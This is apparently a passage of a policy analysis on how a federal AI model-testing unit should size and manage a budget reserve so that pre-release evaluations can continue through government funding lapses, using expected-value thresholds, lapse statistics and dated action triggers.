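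A cheaper plan would rely on the department's lawyers to classify upkeep and incident advice as excepted work. The reserve would then have to cover only the test, at $259,000 for 43 days. But the people with the most urgent jobs would work for six weeks without pay, and losing them would hurt the unit most.

Swanson and colleagues suggest another way to choose the size of the reserve. They plot the rising cost of a longer disruption against the falling cost of a slower recovery, and recommend the point where the two lines cross. This is only a rough guide, because the total cost is not necessarily lowest there. A reserve is the right size when adding another dollar to it would do about as much good as spending that dollar on current work.

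### When a dollar is worth holding

Let a dollar spent on ordinary work now be worth 1. If the unit holds the dollar and needs it in a lapse, the dollar is worth v, which is above 1 because the protected work is more urgent. If the unit doesn't need it, the dollar is worth r, which is below 1 because the money arrives late and Congress may take it back.

If p is the chance that the unit will need the dollar, holding it is worth pv + (1 − p)r on average. The unit should hold it if that comes to at least 1, which means:

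p ≥ (1 − r) / (v − r)

The table gives the lowest value of p at which holding makes sense.

| Value in a lapse | Unused money expires (r = 0) | Unused money keeps half its value (r = 0.5) | Unused money keeps most of its value (r = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 2 | 50% | 33% | 9.1% |
| v = 5 | 20% | 11% | 2.4% |
| v = 10 | 10% | 5.3% | 1.1% |

Setting v at 5 means that the managers would give up $5 of ordinary work to have another $1 for protected work during a lapse. This judgement is easier to defend for a test that must finish before a launch than for a conference. For the conference, v is about 1, and the unit should not hold any money for it.

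A value of 0.9 for r is reasonable if Congress usually leaves balances alone. Liebman and Mahoney treat money as worth about 5 per cent less after a year's delay. If there is also a 5 per cent chance of losing the balance, r is 0.90 (0.95 × 0.95). If that chance were 50 per cent, r would fall to 0.475, and with v at 5 the threshold would rise to 11.6 per cent.

Legislators may object when an agency carries over unspent money, or cut its next budget in response. In 2008 Senator Tom Coburn criticised the Department of Justice for rolling over unspent money instead of returning it to taxpayers. In Liebman and Mahoney's model, an agency saves nothing if Congress cuts its next budget by a dollar for every dollar it carries over. But if there is even a 25 per cent chance that Congress will leave the balance alone, the model still produces more than half of the benefit of carryover.

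### What carryover authority changes

When v is 5, carryover that keeps 90 per cent of the money's value lowers the threshold from 20 per cent to 2.4 per cent, because in a quiet year the unit loses only ten cents of each unused dollar instead of the whole dollar.

Carryover also lets the unit lawfully spend the money when a lapse begins. The 20 per cent threshold applies only to money that is still valid during the lapse, such as two-year money in its second year. One-year and stopgap money will have expired by then, so the unit should spend it or commit it to a contract before the lapse.

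Limited carryover would be enough for a unit of this size. Liebman and Mahoney report that the Department of Justice may roll over up to 4 per cent of its annual revenue for technology and related projects, and that Canada lets agencies carry over up to 5 per cent of their budgets. Four per cent of $10 million would pay for about 36 days of protected work, and 5 per cent would pay for about 45.

A short grace period for spending unused money would also help. In Liebman and Mahoney's model, four extra months achieve 90 per cent of the benefit of full carryover. For this unit, money it could spend until the end of January would cover a 76-day lapse that began on 1 October, or the first 51 days of one that began on 12 December.

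### How likely is a lapse?

Estimates of p depend heavily on which years are included. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Gaps* (2026) lists 23 gaps since fiscal 1977, in 16 of 50 fiscal years (32 per cent). The share is 4 of 30 years (13 per cent) from fiscal 1997 onwards, but 4 of 13 (31 per cent) from fiscal 2014 onwards. Some of these gaps affected only a few departments, so any one unit's chance of being affected is lower.

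A run of years with on-time stopgaps can also mislead planners. In September 2025, OMB told agencies that Congress had passed a stopgap by 30 September in each of the past 10 fiscal years. The 43-day lapse began days later. The claim also left out the lapses of January 2018 and December 2018, which started when later stopgaps ran out. Fifteen of the 23 gaps on the Congressional Research Service's list began after the fiscal year was under way, so a unit needs to stay prepared beyond the start of October.

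A late budget is far more predictable than a funding lapse. According to the Pew Research Center, Congress had passed none of its annual spending bills by 1 October in 13 of 15 recent fiscal years. The unit should therefore plan to start every fiscal year on stopgap funding, and use the holding rule only for lapses.

For the December 2026 deadline, the Polymarket figure of 17.5 per cent that The Rio Times reported is a usable estimate of the chance that the unit will need the first day's money. The chance of needing the fortieth day's money is lower, because most lapses end sooner. Of the eight lapses since fiscal 1996, five lasted more than 10 full days, three more than 30, two more than 40 and one 75. Multiplying the share of lapses that exceeded a given length by 17.5 per cent gives the chance that a lapse happens and lasts that long.

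| Length of lapse | Share of gaps since fiscal 1996 | Chance for this deadline |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 full days | 5 of 8 | 10.9% |
| More than 30 full days | 3 of 8 | 6.6% |
| More than 40 full days | 2 of 8 | 4.4% |
| 75 full days | 1 of 8 | 2.2% |

If v is 5 and r is 0.9, the unit should hold enough for a lapse of about six weeks, because 4.4 per cent is above the 2.4 per cent threshold. It should not hold enough for 75 days, because 2.2 per cent is just below the threshold. If unused money expires, the threshold rises to 20 per cent and the unit should hold nothing, since even the first day's figure is only 17.5 per cent. These results rest on eight lapses, the longest of which affected only Homeland Security, so the difference between 2.2 and 2.4 per cent is not reliable.

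The unit may also face more than one deadline in a year. Two independent deadlines, each with a 17.5 per cent chance of a lapse, would give a 32 per cent chance of at least one. Expiring money would then pass the test for the first day but not for the fortieth. If the money can be carried over, it passes for the first day whether the chance is 13, 17.5 or 32 per cent, so the managers can decide whether to fund that day without settling which estimate is right.

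### Dated triggers

Managers who wait until a lapse looks certain will be too late to sign contracts. The plan therefore sets actions for 60, 30 and 5 days before any funding deadline. The last column shows the dates if Congress extends the stopgap to 31 March, as the White House has suggested. Trapnell reports that some Democrats prefer February, which would make the dates earlier.

| Time left | Action | For 11 December 2026 | For 31 March 2027 |
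|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | Confirm the usable balance, update the ranking and p, start urgent contracts | 12 October | 30 January |
| 30 days | Sign contracts, settle access with developers, postpone the conference | 11 November | 1 March |
| 5 days | Start no long test runs, save all work, check the on-call rota | 6 December | 26 March |

All three dates before the December deadline fell on days when federal offices were closed (Columbus Day, Veterans Day and a Sunday), so the unit would have to act on the working day before each one.

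At 60 days, the managers ask the budget office to state in writing how much carryover they may use, for what purpose and until when. They also ask whether the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has apportioned it. Under OMB's Circular A-11, an existing apportionment of multi-year money stays valid during a funding lapse.

At 30 days, the unit commits money for the computing the pre-release test will need and asks the developer to keep the model available if federal staff have to pause. It also tells the department when its staffing would change, because Circular A-11 requires a lapse plan to identify when employees' furlough status may change and the legal basis for each change. The seven testers would be furloughed after day 16, and money for the other seven protected staff would run out after day 76.

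With five days left, the testers save unfinished runs every night and record the settings. The managers prepare each person's furlough notice but don't send it until the budget office allows agencies to tell employees their individual status. Once the President signs a new stopgap, the unit restarts any paused runs, keeps the reserve and calculates the next three dates.

Sometimes there is no time for the first two triggers. President Trump signed the current stopgap on 2 September, according to International Business Times UK, giving agencies 100 days' notice. But the Homeland Security stopgap that became law on 3 February 2026 lasted only ten days. On 13 February, Vought (2026), in *Status of Department of Homeland Security Operations*, told the department to start an orderly shutdown because its money would expire at 11.59 that night. If a new deadline is less than 60 days away, the unit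 should carry out every overdue action on the first day, starting with the contracts.

The unit should also rehearse this plan once a year. A sample policy by Swanson and colleagues requires annual tests of the recovery arrangements and the people who carry them out. The unit could stop an evaluation on a Monday, hand the records to a second tester and see whether that person can restart it within four days.

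### What the reserve costs in tests

Suppose the unit completes ten pre-release tests a year, at $220,000 each. Building a reserve of $471,000 in one year would mean about two fewer tests that year, and building the larger $833,000 reserve would mean nearly four fewer. A developer might launch a dangerous model that year that the unit hadn't tested, and nobody could say afterwards whether spending the reserve on tests would have made the difference.

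After that, the cost of the reserve depends on how much unused money carries over. If unused money expired each September, the unit would run almost 11 fewer tests over five years without a lapse. If r is 0.9, keeping the reserve full takes about $47,000 a year, and the unit would run roughly one fewer test over the same five years. The unit could also build the reserve over three years by saving $157,000 a year, but it would be short of money if the lapse came in the first year.

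### Where the plan fails

The reserve can fund the protected work only if that work falls within the purpose Congress set for it. The Department of Justice's rollover fund, for example, can pay for capital equipment and for certain data, finance and payroll systems. A testing unit with a fund on similar terms could buy servers during a lapse but probably could not pay the staff who use them. Staff pay accounts for 70 per cent of this unit's protected costs. Even if the purpose covers the work, the unit cannot spend the reserve if the White House budget office refuses to apportion it.

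The plan also depends on people staying. If each of the 16 employees sent home has a 5 per cent chance of leaving during the lapse, there is a 56 per cent chance that at least one will go. The protected staff may leave too. If three of the seven testers resign in the second week, the unit will still have the money for their salaries but won't have time to recruit and train replacements before the launch. Training a second person for each important test would help more than adding another month's money to the reserve, although it would take time from current tests.

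The unit could not sensibly build a reserve large enough to cover a year-long gap. The protected work would cost $4 million over that year, as much as 18 tests. Secure upkeep alone would cost $700,000, so a $471,000 reserve would run out after about eight months even if every other task stopped. No lapse since fiscal 1977 has lasted close to a year, but a cut or a withheld budget easily could.

The unit therefore needs a date on which it will stop waiting for a budget. If it has no budget by day 60, it could return or delete the developers' models, which would reduce the cost of guarding what is left. It could then transfer its private tests to another agency or an outside evaluator. The managers have to arrange the transfer with the recipient and the developers while the unit is still open, because the recipient needs secure storage and the developers' consent before it can take anything.
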